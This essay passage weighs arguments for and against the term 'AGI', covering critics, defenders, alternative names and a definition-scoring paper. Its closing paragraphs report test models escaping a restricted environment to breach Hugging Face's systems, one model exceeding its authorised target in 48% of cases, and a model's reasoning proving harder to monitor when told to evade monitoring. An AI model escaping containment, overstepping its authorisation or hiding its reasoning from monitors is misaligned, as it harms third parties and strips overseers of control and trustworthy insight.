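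Hanna and Bender think some people benefit from the term's vagueness. They argue that definitions of AGI mostly suit the finances of the organisations trying to build it, or the beliefs of fringe movements. They cite the $100 billion threshold and Mark Zuckerberg's admission that he has no "one-sentence, pithy definition". They think the promise of AGI helps executives attract public money and avoid accountability, and that it helped to motivate a ten-year ban on state AI laws that the US House of Representatives passed in 2025.

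The history of the Microsoft contract supports the charge that definitions of AGI follow commercial interests. But some of Hanna and Bender's other examples have little to do with the word. California's governor suggested technology could help with traffic and homelessness, and the investor Marc Andreessen predicted that it would "crash wages", but both were talking about "AI". People would still make such promises if everyone stopped saying "AGI". Hanna and Bender also describe chatbots as proficient at one thing, predicting words, and treat autonomous science as an inflated promise. That part of the essay is much less convincing now that AI has solved major open problems in mathematics.

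Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at Berkeley, raised a more basic objection when she told Scientific American, "There's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural." Different problems need different abilities, and some of these conflict. Young children, for example, learn quickly and flexibly, but that flexibility also makes them poor at long-term planning. This is a good argument against treating intelligence as a single quantity, but it doesn't rule out using "general" to mean breadth.

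### The case for keeping it

In their 2023 essay *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that the leading language models were already general, since they could handle a huge range of subjects and tasks, including some they weren't trained for. The models had many flaws, but so did ENIAC, the 1945 machine that people now regard as the first general-purpose electronic computer. On this view, "AGI" is useful for distinguishing such models from programs built for one job.

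Toner agrees that the word once did this well, when every AI system was narrow. She compares the concept to a cloud: from a distance, everyone can see roughly where it is, and the fuzzy edges don't matter. Now that AI has entered the cloud, it meets some definitions of AGI and falls well short of others, so the word no longer gives people a clear direction.

Toner also explains why this happened. If AI had progressed evenly, say from a mouse's level to a chimpanzee's and then a person's, it might have met every definition at about the same time. Because its abilities are uneven, it may meet them years apart. She thinks ChatGPT was already general in a meaningful way in 2022, and that people should have dropped the term then. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig would presumably agree with her about ChatGPT's breadth, but they drew the opposite conclusion about the word.

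Another argument for keeping the word is that people need a shared name for something before they can prepare for it. A city can plan for "a major earthquake" without agreeing on the exact magnitude, and governments may find it easier to discuss the risks of advanced AI if the public already has a word for it, even a rough one.

This works less well once people ask when or how AGI will arrive. In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), 76% of respondents thought scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. That figure is hard to plan around without knowing what each respondent meant by "AGI", and "current methods" have changed since then.

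Small differences in wording can shift forecasts by decades. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* cites expert surveys in which the median date was 2047 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, but 2116 for full automation of labour.

A specific threshold can be a better basis for planning than the term AGI. OpenAI has a "critical" level for cybersecurity, which a model reaches if it could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. When the company realised that Astra might reach this level, it delayed the release for more safety testing. It then limited access to the strongest hacking abilities to a small group of trusted testers. OpenAI could do both without deciding whether Astra was AGI.

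### Narrower definitions and other names

People who want to keep "AGI" could insist that anyone who uses the term define it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* proposes a procedure for judging such definitions before anyone uses them to settle a dispute. Anyone applying the procedure scores each definition on five criteria and then asks who wrote it, who profits from it, who certifies that a system meets it and who can revise it.

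The paper applies this procedure to the claim that current AI systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks:

| What the definition is based on | Verdict on the claim |
|---|---|
| Performance on tasks | Supported |
| Levels of performance and breadth | Not supported |
| A profile of human cognitive abilities | Not supported |
| Efficiency in learning new skills | Not supported |
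| Economic value | Undecided without evidence that AI is replacing workers |
| Rejection of AGI as a yes-or-no category | No verdict |

One researcher chose the definitions, scored them and applied them, using sources from 2024 and 2025. Other people or newer evidence might lead to different verdicts. But the exercise shows that someone could accept every test result behind the claim and still reject it, so more results alone wouldn't settle the matter.

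The proposal to settle definitions first is sensibly limited to contracts, laws and announcements that depend on the word "AGI". Researchers who study how AI systems behave and what risks they pose can continue without an agreed definition.

Other people prefer a new name. Dario Amodei uses "powerful AI", and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy popularised "transformative AI". Yann LeCun is one of Goldfeder's co-authors, who propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence". Each name moves the emphasis and creates problems of its own:

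| Term | What it measures | Likely confusion |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI | Ability beyond a Nobel Prize winner's in most relevant fields, with the independence to work for days or weeks | The name could describe any impressive system, and a system may meet only part of the definition |
| Transformative AI | Effects on society as large as those of the agricultural or industrial revolution | The effects also depend on laws, prices and how quickly people adopt the technology |
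| Superhuman adaptable intelligence | Ability to learn to outperform people at anything important they do, and to fill gaps where people have no skill | Someone has to decide which tasks are important |
| General-purpose AI | Usefulness for many different purposes | It sounds almost the same as AGI |
| Superintelligence | Ability far beyond people's in most or all areas | It is as fuzzy as AGI, though still further away |

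"Transformative AI" differs most from the other terms because it describes consequences. An extremely capable system might not qualify if its developer never released it, while a cheaper, less capable one might if every business adopted it. The term is therefore useful to economists, but engineers can't use it to decide what to test.

Toner suggests that anyone predicting a dramatic change should name the milestone that would cause it. Fully automated AI research might make AI improve extremely quickly. AI as adaptable as people might cause lasting mass unemployment. AI that could supply its own energy and chips might no longer need people. These milestones give people something specific to argue about, although they are still hard to define precisely and no single word covers them all.

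### What a capability-based question leaves out

The critics would instead ask how closely a static model can match human work on tasks people need done. This avoids both picturing the model as a brain and looking for a single moment when AGI arrives. But Toner quotes the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra's complaint that people interpret phrases like "cognitive tasks" and "virtually all" in very different ways. The same could happen with "match" and "tasks people need done", so anyone who asks the critics' question still needs to define those terms.

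The question also leaves out autonomy, which Business Standard reads as half of the charter's definition. Two systems may produce equally good contracts even if one works from a single sentence and the other needs a lawyer to direct every step. A supporter of the question can answer that testers should report how much help each system received, and that they can also set vaguer and longer assignments. These tests would still show little about which projects a system would choose if nobody gave it an assignment.

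Learning also seems to disappear, because the weights are fixed. Supporters can reply that tests already measure how much a static model improves with notes and practice. A harder problem is that models now help make other models. OpenAI told reporters that earlier models had a significant role in supervising Astra's training, a first for the company. A test of Astra's office work wouldn't show how much it could contribute to its successor. Testers could include AI research among the tasks, since the companies building these systems need it done. But they would then be measuring one of Toner's milestones, and a single average over all kinds of work would hide the result.

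The most serious omission is danger, because lists of useful work leave out harmful acts such as breaking into a stranger's computer. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from their restricted environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later built a test based on the incident. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases, while Astra did so in none. A score for completed work alone could fail to show that difference.

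Calling both models AGI, or neither, would also miss the difference. A supporter can also point out that OpenAI found the difference by observing what the models did, so a functional test can be designed to cover dangerous behaviour. That is a good answer as long as a model behaves the same way outside tests. OpenAI found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than Sol's in tests where the models were told to evade monitoring. If monitoring becomes less reliable, good behaviour in a test will be weaker evidence of how a model behaves elsewhere.
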